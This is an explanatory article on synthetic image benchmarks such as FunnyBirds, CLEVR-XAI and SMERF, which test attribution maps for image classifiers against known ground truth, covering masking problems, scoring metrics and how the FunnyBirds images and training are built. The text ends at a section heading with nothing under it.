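# Synthetic image benchmarks that score explanations by their sufficient and irrelevant parts

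## Why explanations are tested on artificial images

An image classifier takes a picture and scores each class on a fixed list, such as species of bird. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. Training on labelled examples sets a network's millions of internal numbers, but nobody can tell from those numbers why the network made a prediction. Researchers have built hundreds of explanation methods, which report the parts of an input that a model's output depended on. These methods often give different explanations of the same prediction, and for an ordinary photograph nobody knows which one is right. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) calls this disagreement between methods a fundamental open challenge.

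In synthetic image benchmarks, the designers generate the images by computer and decide what separates one class from another, so they have a known answer to check an explanation against.

An example from *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (Yi, Kim and colleagues, 2020) shows why explanations are tested on artificial images. VGG19, a well-known network that sorts everyday photographs into classes, classified a photograph of a bird as "ptarmigan", a kind of grouse, with a probability of 0.44. A network first computes a raw score for each class, called the logit, and then converts the logits to probabilities. The logit of the class being explained is the target logit. A popular way to explain such an output is an attribution map, which gives every pixel a number for its contribution. Laid over the photograph in colour, the map becomes a heatmap.

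### A convincing map

A heatmap can highlight only the bird in a photograph without reflecting what the classifier learned, though most people would accept it as an explanation. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), a review of how researchers test explanations, cites a demonstration by Julius Adebayo and colleagues that some attribution maps look very much like the output of an edge detector, which uses nothing from the classifier. When a bird is photographed against a plain background, most of the edges are on the bird, so a map of this kind would highlight it whatever the network had learned.

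If the heatmap highlights the background, either the method has failed or it has correctly shown that the network recognises ptarmigans by their surroundings. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that looking at the picture cannot distinguish these two cases. A viewer judges the heatmap from the image and its label, but the true explanation depends on the image and the model.

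### What masking does to a photograph

The obvious next step is to hide the pixels that the map ranks highest and see whether the network's score falls. Insertion and deletion curves, which *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes as the standard benchmarks for attribution maps, use this idea. New methods are still tested this way. For example, *Learn to Rank* (2026) evaluates its method by progressively removing the highest-ranked regions of each image and tracking a classifier's accuracy, then doing the same with the lowest-ranked regions.

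When Yi and colleagues followed an earlier method and filled part of the ptarmigan with random values, the probability fell from 0.44 to 0.19. Filling part of the background the same way lowered it further, to 0.16. They conclude that the noise itself lowered the probability by making the picture out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the network's training images, so the result doesn't show that the background matters more than the bird. Grey fill has the same defect, because grey is a colour like any other in a photograph. When they had a generative network fill the gap with plausible pixels, changing the background no longer made a notable difference.

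That supports their reading but doesn't prove it, because a filler that replaces a patch of background with more of the same background would also hide a real dependence on the background.

The damage is also uneven, which matters when ranking methods. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compares attribution maps with random masking and finds that performance decays differently when the masked pixels are isolated than when they are adjacent. Two maps can therefore highlight equally informative pixels and still get different scores because one map's pixels are more scattered.

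In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) sharpen this complaint, using text classifiers. They argue that when one particular trained network's confidence falls, the changed input is clearly the cause, but they question what determined the new confidence value. For example, a network might learn to rate the sentiment of single words. To measure how much a word matters, the tester replaces it with a special blank token that never occurred in training. The network learned nothing about this token from the data, so its output for the token comes largely from its random starting weights and its designer's settings. The importance score therefore depends on those weights and settings too, but its readers take it for something the network learned.

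Each repair has a drawback. A tester can retrain the network on masked images so that masks become familiar, but then the test concerns a different network from the one that needed explaining. The masks can also reveal the class to the retrained network. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) gives the example of a task where the class is whether an object is on the left or the right of the image. With a reasonable map, the tester masks the object, but the position of the hole still reveals the class.

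Hase and colleagues mixed inputs with missing features into the original training instead, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six text datasets. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) do something similar for images in *FunnyBirds*, a benchmark of computer-drawn birds. A program can render the same bird again without its beak, so there is no hole in the image to fill, and the network has already been trained on birds with missing parts.

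### Two correct answers

Even clean interventions leave open what an explanation should agree with. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues separate two notions of ground truth that people easily confuse. The first is the features that determine the label in the process that generated the data. The second is the features that influence the trained model's prediction, whether or not the model learned the right relationship.

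A network that has learned a shortcut relies on parts of the image that don't determine the label. The usual example is Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting cut-out birds onto photographs of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, so the label depends only on the bird. But 4,555 of the 4,795 training pictures put the bird on its matching background, and only 56 show a waterbird on land. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) trained a standard network on these pictures in the ordinary way. It reached 93.6% accuracy overall and 74.9% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When they left the mismatched pictures out of training, accuracy fell to 68.4% overall and 33.4% on the worst combination. Guessing would score 50%, so 33.4% means that the network was relying more on the background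 than on the bird. Large general models have this weakness too. Qwen3-VL, told to ignore the background, scored 86.5% overall and 70.6% on its worst combination.

According to the data, the bird should explain such a network's output, but the network often relies on the water. A heatmap that highlights the water may therefore be correct even though it looks like a mistake, and one that highlights the bird may be wrong even though it looks right. The way to find out is to intervene on the network, and even half-artificial images help with this. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) keeps the bird fixed, swaps the background using the dataset's own pasting procedure, and measures how much the score changes, without blacking out any part of the image.

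Confusing the two answers has practical consequences. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) planted shortcuts, such as a coloured square in the corner, in pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds. They then trained networks with an extra penalty meant to pull attribution onto the garment. The share of attribution that fell on the garment rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on pictures with the shortcut scrambled rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures that showed only the garment raised that accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points on average. The penalty therefore shifted the maps towards the approved answer much more than it shifted the networks' behaviour, and a test that only compared maps with the approved answer would have counted it as a success.

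Hesse and colleagues estimate how much each part of a bird matters by removing it and recording the change in the model's output. They acknowledge that the result is only loosely a "ground truth". The full causal structure of a network is the network itself, which is too complex for anyone to understand. Removing parts one at a time gives a simplified approximation, and it assumes that the network handles each part separately, which may not be true.

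### Enough parts, and no others

With drawn birds, both answers can be given in terms of parts, which are components that can be named and removed, such as a beak or a tail. For example, a set might contain three species that all have the same yellow feet. Species A has a hooked beak and a red tail, species B has a hooked beak and a blue tail, and species C has a straight beak and a red tail. A shares its beak with B and its tail with C, so neither part identifies A alone, but only A has both. The two parts form a sufficient set, meaning a smallest group of parts that occurs together in only one class. For B, the blue tail is sufficient by itself.

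A part outside one sufficient set can still matter to a network, because a class can have more than one such set. If B also had spotted wings that no other species has, either its tail or its wings would be enough to identify it. One network might rely on the tail and ignore the wings, another might do the reverse, and both would be perfectly accurate. The drawings alone are not enough to tell which parts a given network ignores. FunnyBirds therefore uses both notions of ground truth, taking sufficiency from the design of the classes and irrelevance from the behaviour of the model. It counts a part or background object as irrelevant if removing it lowers the target logit by less than 5%.

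The benchmarks score explanations both on including the sufficient parts and on leaving out irrelevant ones, because a poor explanation can get a perfect score on either measure alone. The two measures are like recall and precision in a library search. Recall is the share of the relevant books that the search returned, and precision is the share of the returned books that are relevant. Returning the whole library gives perfect recall but is useless. Likewise, an explanation for species A that lists beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail contains the sufficient set but doesn't show which of those parts identify the bird. One that lists only the beak includes nothing irrelevant but misses half of what identifies the bird.

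Hesse and colleagues make this comparison when they introduce distractibility, which scores how well an explanation leaves out irrelevant parts, to balance their completeness scores. The analogy is loose because distractibility measures errors relative to the number of irrelevant parts, while precision measures them relative to the length of the list.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

Most of the terms in FunnyBirds come from the review by Nauta and colleagues. They searched the titles of papers from twelve large computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 and kept 361, of which 312 introduced a new explanation method. Of those 312, one in three offered only anecdotal evidence (individual examples that look convincing), 58% included a quantitative test, and 22% included a study with human subjects. Even the papers with measurements tended to be narrow, with 73 testing exactly one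 property of the explanation, often its agreement with what people expected to see.

The review splits the quality of an explanation into twelve properties. Agreement with expectations is one of them, under the name coherence, and the reviewers insist on keeping it apart from correctness. FunnyBirds builds its main scores on three others:

- Correctness is how faithful the explanation is to the model, whether or not the model's prediction is any good. The review's motto for it is "nothing but the truth".
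- Completeness is how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers, "the whole truth". It can refer to the model's internal reasoning or only to its output.
- Contrastivity is how well the explanation discriminates between outcomes. An explanation for "ptarmigan" should differ from one for another class on the same photograph.

The remaining eight are consistency, continuity, covariate complexity, compactness, composition, confidence, context and controllability. Two extreme cases in the review show that correctness and completeness do not always occur together. An explanation consisting of one relevant pixel may be correct but is hardly complete. One consisting of the entire image is complete with respect to the output, but the importance it gives to individual pixels is probably wrong.

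One test in the review is the controlled synthetic data check. The tester creates a dataset on which a model should follow a known line of reasoning, trains the model, and checks whether the explanation shows that reasoning. In one example, the images show artificial flowers whose classes differ in colour, so the explanation should mark the coloured area. The review classifies the check mainly under correctness, but notes that it also bears on completeness, at least for which features discriminate between classes. Hesse and colleagues classify it under completeness.

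The check works only if the model has learned the intended reasoning, a condition the review describes as important. Near-perfect accuracy is the usual evidence that it has. In its online catalogue of such tests, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) says the approach's central assumption is that a model with accurate predictions uses the intended rationale. DFKI adds that a dataset should ideally allow only one valid rationale, but many datasets allow more than one.

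A model can score almost perfectly without reasoning as intended. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, trained a detector to separate genuine product photographs from AI-generated ones. On pictures of products that weren't in the training data, it scored 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the genuine photographs were stored in one file format and the generated ones in another. When the researchers converted the generated pictures to the format of the genuine ones, the score dropped to 0.7254. Anyone who had taken 0.9999 as proof of the intended reasoning would have judged explanations against the wrong answer. A program that renders and saves every class in the same way removes that cue, but its designer still has to make sure that the classes differ only where they are supposed to.

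## Choosing how the correct answer is fixed

After removing stray cues such as the file format, a designer decides what counts as the right explanation. The simplest choice is to make the class depend on one region of the image, so that a good explanation should highlight that region. Some designers instead set the importance of each object in advance. Others measure it on the trained network by removing objects from the image. Each choice requires a different assumption about what the network learned.

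### A region that decides the class

Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017), in *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, presented an8Flower, a set of computer-drawn flowers, as the first dataset made for evaluating visual explanations. They wanted to avoid two common tests, studies with human viewers and scores for how well an explanation map locates whole objects. The first is subjective, and the second favours methods that are good at locating objects, regardless of what the network used.

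In one version of an8Flower, the colour of a single fixed part of the flower determines which of six classes the image belongs to. In the other, which has twelve classes, the class depends on both the colour and which part has it. A mask marks the deciding part in every image. To score a map, Oramas and colleagues kept the pixels above a cut-off, then divided the number of pixels in both the kept area and the mask by the number in at least one of them. This score, called the intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect match.

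This design assumes that the network uses the marked region and that no other region is enough to determine the class. The second assumption can fail, as in a toy dataset from the same year by Ross and colleagues. *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026), a review of benchmarks with artificial correct answers, describes the dataset. Its images are 5 by 5 pixels, and either of two rules gives the class: whether the four corners share a colour, or whether the three middle pixels of the top row all differ in colour. A network could learn either rule, so the dataset alone doesn't determine which pixels a correct map should mark.

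Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, checked which part of each image their networks used. Each image in their BlockMNIST set consists of two square blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the class. The other contains a pattern of lines that is the same for both classes. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy on new images. When the researchers blanked out the pattern block, the predictions stayed the same on almost every image.

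They then tested input gradients, the simplest kind of attribution map. The gradient at a pixel is the rate at which the logit changes as that pixel changes. On normally trained networks, the gradients highlighted the line pattern as well as the digit. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage. The digit can appear in either block, so the map for one image also marks where the digit sits in other images. When they fixed the digit in the top block in every image, the gradients highlighted the digit but not the pattern. They also proved that, on a simplified dataset, training a very wide network with one hidden layer can produce a classifier whose gradient is equally large in every block where the signal could occur and zero in the blocks where it never does.

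Whether the gradient is wrong here is debatable. A network that has to find a digit in either block must respond to pixels in both, so a small change to the line pattern may change its logit. The gradient correctly measures that sensitivity, but it doesn't show which block decided this prediction. BlockMNIST counts the highlighted pattern as an error because its designers chose to define importance by which block decided the prediction. Their blanking test was also fairly coarse, since a logit can fall a good deal before the predicted class changes. FunnyBirds is stricter and allows the target logit to drop by at most 5%.

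### Asking about one object among several

An an8Flower image has one flower, always of the same size, so a map can't go wrong by marking a different object. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) makes that error possible with 10,000 rendered scenes, each containing 3 to 10 cubes, spheres and cylinders on a grey surface. The objects come in eight colours, two sizes and two materials. The classifier receives a scene and a question, such as what the tiny cyan sphere is made of, and picks one of 28 answers. The correct region depends on the question, so two questions about the same image can have different correct regions.

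For 39,761 simple questions, the mask covers the one object that the question is about. Another 100,000 questions involve counting, comparing or locating objects, and several objects may matter. Arras and colleagues saw no single way to decide which ones do, so they made three masks for each question from the program that computes its answer. The narrowest contains only objects that the question has to single out, and the widest contains every object returned by any step of the program.

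They used two scores:

- Mass accuracy is the attribution inside the mask divided by the attribution in the whole image.
- Rank accuracy looks only at the order of the pixels. If the mask has K pixels, it is the share of the K highest-ranked pixels that lie inside the mask.

The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and the researchers scored the maps for those answers. The table gives average scores for five of the methods they tested.

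| Method | How it builds the map | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Share of attribution on any object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) | Sends the output score back through the layers, dividing it by each neuron's contribution | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients along a path from a featureless image to the real one | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
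| Guided Backpropagation | Computes the gradient but drops negative values on the way back | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | Uses the plain input gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | Combines the outputs of a late layer and enlarges the result to the size of the image | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The last column helps to separate attribution on the wrong objects from attribution on the background. Integrated Gradients put 97% of its attribution on objects but only 71% on the right one, so most of its misplaced attribution was on other objects. Most of Grad-CAM's attribution fell on the empty grey surface.

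These figures are probably better than an ordinary user would get, because Arras and colleagues tuned every method on the benchmark itself. For example, Integrated Gradients needs a featureless starting image, and with the usual black one its mass accuracy was 0.27 instead of 0.71. Scores were also higher on targets of more than 1,000 pixels, rising from 0.49 to 0.82 for the plain gradient and from 0.09 to 0.29 for Grad-CAM. A method can therefore have a low average because it has trouble with small objects rather than because it picks the wrong ones.

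The design assumes that the network answers a question about an object by using that object. Arras and colleagues tested this with questions about colour, whose answers depend only on the object in question. The scores barely changed, with LRP at 0.87 and Grad-CAM still at 0.09. Arras and colleagues concluded that the network relies mainly on the target whatever the question is. This evidence is indirect, because it depends on the same explanation methods that the benchmark is supposed to evaluate. Removing the other objects and checking the answers would have been a more direct test. They also acknowledge that the masks leave out shadows, which the network could use to recognise shapes.

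### Rules that combine objects

When a network needs several objects at once, no single region is the correct answer. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) introduces a benchmark for this case, called SMERF ("saliency method" is another name for a method that produces attribution maps). Its basic images are 64 by 64 pixels and show up to three white objects on black: a letter (A or B), a large box of 10 by 10 pixels and a small box of 4 by 4. The letter can be A, B or absent, and each box can be present or absent, which gives twelve combinations.

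Kim and colleagues labelled these combinations in seven ways to make the networks learn seven different rules. Under one simple rule, the class is 1 whenever the large box is present. Under one of the complex rules, the small box determines the class if the large box is present, and the letter determines it otherwise. For every combination, the benchmark lists the objects that a map should highlight and those it should avoid. Like FunnyBirds, it therefore scores both what an explanation includes and what it leaves out.

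To confirm that a network had learned its rule, they measured its accuracy separately for each combination. This is much better evidence than overall accuracy because many pairs of combinations differ in only one object, so correct answers on both show whether that object affects the prediction. Accuracy was at or near 1.00 for most combinations, and the lowest was 0.90.

The main score is the share of attribution on the correct objects, which is the same as mass accuracy. A second score gives the share on the objects to avoid. Kim and colleagues count a map as successful if more than half of its attribution is on the correct objects. They prefer this to intersection over union, which can miss attribution on wrong objects. For example, suppose a map gives every pixel of the correct object a value of 1 and every pixel of a wrong object 0.8, with 0.75 of the attribution on the correct object,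 0.24 on the wrong one, and the rest on the background. If the evaluator keeps only as many of the highest-valued pixels as the correct object contains, the wrong object is excluded and the intersection over union is a perfect 1.

They tested ten methods, some in several variants. Under the simple rules, most passed the 0.5 mark on average, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), Guided Backpropagation and the related Deconvnet did not. Adding irrelevant objects to a picture drew attribution away from the correct object, even though the rule stayed the same. Under the complex rules, every method's average fell. Only one variant of LRP, on one rule, succeeded on all the combinations with both relevant and irrelevant objects.

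Under the complex rule described above, thirteen of fifteen method variants scored lowest on images containing both the large box and the letter B. The letter is irrelevant in these images because the large box is present, but most methods gave it more attribution than they gave the box.

Part of that low score may come from the answer key. The picture belongs to class 0 because the small box is missing. A map can only mark things that are in the picture, so the key has the large box as the correct area to highlight, though the absence of the small one matters just as much. The attribution on the letter is still wrong, but this limitation makes 0.5 harder to reach than it seems.

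Kim and colleagues also replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. Scores fell again, and even under the simple rules, every method's worst-case score was far below 0.5.

### Small shapes on crowded pictures

A photographic background makes the test more realistic, but it can also reveal the class, as water does in Waterbirds. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) designed a dataset to prevent this. Its six classes are filled and empty circles, squares and triangles. Every shape has a random colour, size, rotation and position, and lies on a crowded illustration from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes share the same pool of backgrounds, and the test images use backgrounds not in the training set.

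The networks reached about 99% accuracy. This is good evidence that they used the shapes, because the backgrounds contain no information about the class. It is weaker evidence of which pixels of a shape they used. One corner may be enough to tell a triangle from a circle, and a map that marked only that corner would then be right about the network but match the mask poorly.

The score is the cosine similarity between the map and the mask. The evaluator treats each as a vector of pixel values, multiplies them pixel by pixel, adds up the products and divides the sum by the lengths of both vectors. The result is 1 if the map is proportional to the mask and 0 if they don't overlap.

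This score can rank maps differently than mass accuracy does. For example, an object might cover ten pixels of a 100-pixel image. Map A gives 1 to five of the object's pixels and 0 to everything else. Map B gives 1 to all ten and 0.2 to the other ninety.

| Score | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Mass accuracy | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Intersection over union, with a cut-off of 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.71 | 0.86 |

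A scores higher on mass accuracy because all of its attribution is inside the object, while B scores higher on the other two metrics because it covers the whole object. If the network used only those five pixels, A is the better explanation, but the mask can't show which pixels the network used. An evaluator who expects a network to use fragments of an object should therefore prefer mass accuracy, and check separately that the map doesn't leave out something important.

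Domeniconi and colleagues used the dataset mainly to judge the scores used for ordinary photographs, which have no mask. They ran ten explanation methods on four networks and measured how closely each score correlated with cosine similarity. They then repeated the comparison on FunnyBirds, using its overall score as the reference. Average Drop, a widely used measure of how much confidence a network loses when only the highlighted areas remain, had the lowest correlation in both comparisons.

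The same score came out worst against both references, which is some evidence in favour of both because they were built differently. The results for the best score were less consistent. ARCC, the researchers' own combination of three measures, came out best on the shapes. On FunnyBirds, it did about as well as ROAD, one of those three measures, which compares the effect of removing the highest-ranked pixels with that of removing the lowest-ranked ones. Another of the three rewards maps that highlight a small area. Many of the shapes are small, so that dataset may suit ARCC particularly well.

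### Importance set in advance

A mask marks everything inside it as equally important. Some designers have tried to capture differences in importance, either by comparing networks or by giving each object a weight.

Yang and Kim used the first approach in 2019 with BAM (Benchmarking Attribution Methods). They cut objects such as dogs out of photographs and pasted them into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms. Each picture has labels for both its object and its scene, so the same pictures can train one network to recognise objects and another to recognise scenes. A pasted dog should affect the object network's output more than the scene network's.

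The review by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describes two of BAM's scores. The model contrast score is the difference between the two networks in the attribution given to the dog's region. The input dependence rate uses only the scene network and compares the region's attribution with and without the dog. Attribution should be lower with the dog, because the dog covers part of the scene that the network could have used.

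These comparisons need a weaker assumption than a mask does. The scene network can rely on the dog to some extent, as long as it does so less than the object network. But the score shows only whether attribution moves in the right direction. DFKI lists BAM among the synthetic datasets that may allow more than one valid line of reasoning.

According to Shah and colleagues, Yang and Kim found that several more elaborate methods were more likely than plain gradients to highlight things that didn't matter. On BlockMNIST, plain gradients also highlighted things that didn't matter. Both results can be true because BAM compares gradients with other methods, while BlockMNIST compares them with a mask, and gradients can do better than other methods without matching the mask.

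Assigning weights to objects is a more ambitious way to fix the correct answer. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2023) describes one set of images containing up to two each of circles, squares and crosses, and another containing circles at three brightness levels. A formula turns the contents of each image into a label. In its simplest form, it scales the number of objects of each kind to between 0 and 1, multiplies the three results by weights of 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18, and adds them up. A network learns to predict the label from the image. The weights serve as the correct answer, so a map should give the first kind of object about twice the importance of the second.

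The researchers argue that a network which has learned the formula must have learned its weights. That is plausible for the simple sum, but a second version of the formula puts each count through a sine curve, which flattens towards the top. If two circles count as the maximum of 1, the first circle raises the label by 0.39 and the second by 0.16. The answer key uses a weight of 0.55 in both cases. The key describes the formula as a whole and may poorly describe what a circle contributes to a particular image.

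To check the weights, they used LIME, an explanation method that hides different combinations of regions and fits a simple model to the network's outputs. An image has at most six objects, so they could try every combination, 64 at most. They measured the distance between LIME's maps and the answer key on a scale from 0, for identical maps, to 1. For the trained networks, the distance was between 0.07 and 0.09 with every combination, compared with between 0.29 and 0.87 with the smallest sample.

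This version of LIME comes close to measuring importance directly, because it hides whole objects in every possible combination and records how the network responds. Using it to confirm the correct answer against which other explanation methods will be tested is therefore less circular than it seems.

The check also exposed a problem with a third formula, which sorts images into two classes. An image belongs to class 1 if the number of objects of the first kind, minus half the number of the second, is zero or more. An empty image scores zero, so it also belongs to class 1. Hiding every object therefore leaves the output unchanged for many images in class 1, and LIME has no change to explain. The researchers found their worst results on such images.

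### Importance measured by removal

Removing objects can provide the correct answer as well as check it, and FunnyBirds uses it to provide the answer. The main advantage is that the evaluator no longer has to infer from high accuracy that the network reasons as intended. If the network relies on a background object, the answer includes that object. Removal also gives a number for each part, so the evaluator can test whether an explanation ranks the beak above the feet.

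Removing one part at a time can misclassify parts when either of them is enough on its own. Suppose a bird's tail and wings are each unique to its species, and the network can recognize the species from either. Its logit might be 10 with both parts, 9.8 with only one of them and 3 with neither. Removing just the tail or just the wings lowers the logit by 2%, which is below the 5% limit, so FunnyBirds would count both as irrelevant, although the network needs one of them. Testing every combination of the five parts would reveal this, but it takes 32 versions of each picture.

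### Sixteen designs, little agreement

Most designers have chosen the simpler options. The February 2026 review by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues covers sixteen image designs. According to its table, twelve define the answer by whether an element is present in the image, three set importance in advance, and only FunnyBirds uses interventions. The boundary between the first two groups isn't sharp. The table puts BlockMNIST in the second group and BAM in the first, while the review's text swaps them.

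Most of the designs also give the answer in the same form. In twelve of the sixteen, it is a binary mask, where each pixel either matters or doesn't. Three give graded values or at least a sign, and BAM gives only a comparison. All twelve mask designs use region-based scores, such as mass accuracy or intersection over union.

Five of the sixteen benchmarks can use an evaluator's own photographs. Most of these are mosaics, which place photographs of different classes in a grid and check whether the explanation map for a class falls on the matching tiles. Focus, a score based on such mosaics, works on an existing network without retraining it, so mosaics are the easiest option for testing a network already in use. However, because the tiles are photographs, the evaluator is again uncertain about what the network uses inside each one.

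The reviewers found little agreement on which explanation method is best across the sixteen studies, which together tested 32 methods. Some methods never came first, and the reviewers suggest that these may be unreliable. This is weak evidence, because thirteen of the 32 methods were tested in only one study and so had only one chance to come first.

CLEVR-XAI and SMERF both measure the share of attribution on the correct objects, but some methods rank differently on the two. LRP scored well and Deconvnet poorly on both. However, Guided Backpropagation was among the better methods on CLEVR-XAI and failed even on SMERF's simple rules, while Grad-CAM did very badly on CLEVR-XAI and reasonably well on those rules. The two benchmarks used different networks and images. Arras and colleagues also tuned each method on their benchmark, whereas Kim and colleagues did no systematic search for better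 settings. A ranking from one benchmark therefore applies to its combination of images, network, settings and score, and evaluators should be cautious about applying it to another.

### Which design to use

The choice depends on the claim an evaluator wants to test. The 2026 shapes are good for testing whether a method can locate a small object precisely, because their backgrounds can't reveal the class. SMERF is better for testing whether a method handles rules that combine objects. Of the designs below, only FunnyBirds measures which parts a particular network ignores. An evaluator needs to know this before penalising an explanation for including those parts.

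| Design | What it can score | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| an8Flower | Overlap with the part that gives the class | The network uses that part, and all of it |
| BlockMNIST | Whether a map leaves out a block with no information | A block that doesn't change the prediction should get no attribution |
| CLEVR-XAI | Whether a map follows the question to the right object | The network doesn't use shadows or neighbouring objects |
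| SMERF | Attribution on correct and incorrect objects under a known rule | Marking visible objects is enough, even when a missing one matters |
| 2026 shapes | Pixel-by-pixel match with a small object | The network uses the whole shape |
| BAM | Whether attribution differs in the right direction between networks | The scene network relies on the object less than the object network does |
| Weighted formula | How much importance each kind of object gets | An accurate network has learned the same weights |
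| FunnyBirds | Sufficient parts, irrelevant parts and their order of importance | Parts act separately, and the network handles incomplete birds normally |

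## Building the images and training a model on them

Measuring a part's importance by removing it works only if the network handles incomplete birds as well as complete ones. In FunnyBirds, this depends on how the designers drew the birds and which images they used for training.

### Fifty species from five parts

Hesse and colleagues divided the bird into the smallest parts that have a one-word name and attach directly to the body. Because each part attaches to the body, removing one never leaves another floating. The five parts are the beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The body looks the same in every species and always stays in the picture.

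They designed 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings, which differ in shape, colour or both. That allows 4 × 3 × 4 × 9 × 6 = 2,592 different birds, and they drew 50 of these at random to be the classes. Every species has all five parts. If one had no tail, removing the tail from another bird could turn it into a member of that species, and the network would be right to change its answer.

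To make each image, a program starts with the bare body, adds the parts of one species, scatters objects in the background, and picks the lighting and viewpoint at random. The random choices don't depend on the species, so they shouldn't reveal it. Hesse and colleagues rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images, an average of 1,000 training images and 10 test images per species. They can re-render any test image with one part or one background object missing and everything else unchanged.

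The program also produces a mask for every picture, a second image that shows each part in its own colour. An evaluator needs the masks to work out how much of an attribution map falls on a given part, such as the beak. The left and right wings have different colours in the mask, as do the two eyes and the two feet, but the published evaluation code, *FunnyBirds Framework* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023), scores each pair as one part.

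The birds look like cartoons. Hesse and colleagues also tried photographs as backgrounds and textures on the parts, but the networks learned to ignore these and the results hardly changed, so they kept the simpler pictures. Photographic backgrounds may matter more in other benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues put photographs of stadiums behind the shapes in SMERF, the explanation methods scored worse.

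Realistic images also take computing time to render. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) introduces PseudoKitchens, a set of 12,000 photorealistic scenes with an exact mask for every ingredient. A file for each image records the objects, camera position, lighting and materials, so a user could re-render the scene with changes. Each image takes about 10 seconds to render on a fast graphics card. At that speed, the 50,500 FunnyBirds images would take almost six days, not counting any re-rendering with parts removed.

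### Training on incomplete birds

Hesse and colleagues removed between zero and five randomly chosen parts from each image in half of the training set, so that incomplete birds would not be out-of-distribution.

These pictures need new labels because the remaining parts may fit more than one species. Hesse and colleagues count as correct every species that has all the remaining parts. In the earlier example, species A has a hooked beak and a red tail, B has a hooked beak and a blue tail, and C has a straight beak and a red tail. Suppose their feet, eyes and wings are identical and no other species fits.

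| Parts removed from a picture of A | Species that still fit | Training label |
|---|---|---|
| None | A | A |
| Feet | A | A |
| Tail | A and B | One half each |
| Beak | A and C | One half each |
| Beak and tail | A, B and C | One third each |

A and B look identical without their tails. C doesn't fit because its beak is straight. The missing tail doesn't help identify the species, because every species has a tail and the program removes parts without regard to species.

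Training adjusts the network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its probabilities are from the label. With one correct class, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to that class. With several, Hesse and colleagues average this over all k classes that fit:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ) / k

For the tailless bird, a network that gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each has a loss of 0.69, the lowest possible. A network that gives A 0.98 and B 0.01 has a loss of 2.31, even though the picture was originally an A. Training therefore leads the network to divide its probability between the species when the remaining parts don't determine which one it is. If the label had stayed A, the network could have lowered its loss only by memorising some other difference between that picture and the pictures of tailless Bs, such as an accidental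 detail of the background. With the shared label, memorising such details doesn't lower the loss.

Removing one part usually leaves only one species that fits. With 50 species drawn at random from 2,592, the chance that another species differs from a given bird only in the tail is about one in seven. For the eyes, which come in three kinds, it is about one in 27. Most pictures with a single missing part therefore keep their original label, and the network has to recognise the bird from the other four parts.

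This probably encourages networks to learn several ways of recognising each species. If so, removing one part will more often make it seem irrelevant only because another part can take its place. The training that makes removal a fair test may therefore also make individual parts look less important than in a network trained only on complete birds.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, measured how much this kind of training matters for ordinary photographs. They divided each photograph in ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, into 16 square patches. During training, they blanked out one random patch in half of the photographs and left the other half intact so that the model would also train on complete ones.

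Before this training, a standard network, ResNet-50, classified 76.1% of intact test photographs correctly, but only 41.9% when the researchers deleted the patches whose removal did the most damage. Afterwards, the figures were 76.9% and 54.0%. The gap shrank from 34 points to 23, so the training removed about a third of the apparent damage. Some of the improvement may come from the network learning to use more of the picture, rather than from familiarity with blank squares. The researchers acknowledge that the extra training could change a model's behaviour, but they found almost no effect on its accuracy or the features it had learned.

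The patches lie on a fixed grid because a hole in the shape of an object might reveal the class. But the squares cut across objects, so the test can't isolate a part such as a beak or a tail. FunnyBirds avoids this trade-off by rendering the bird again without that part.

The ImageNet test deletes one patch at a time, so Hesse and colleagues train on pictures with at most one missing patch. But some FunnyBirds scores require removing several parts at once, so the training pictures for that benchmark include birds with any number of parts missing, down to the bare body.

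### Checks before scoring explanations

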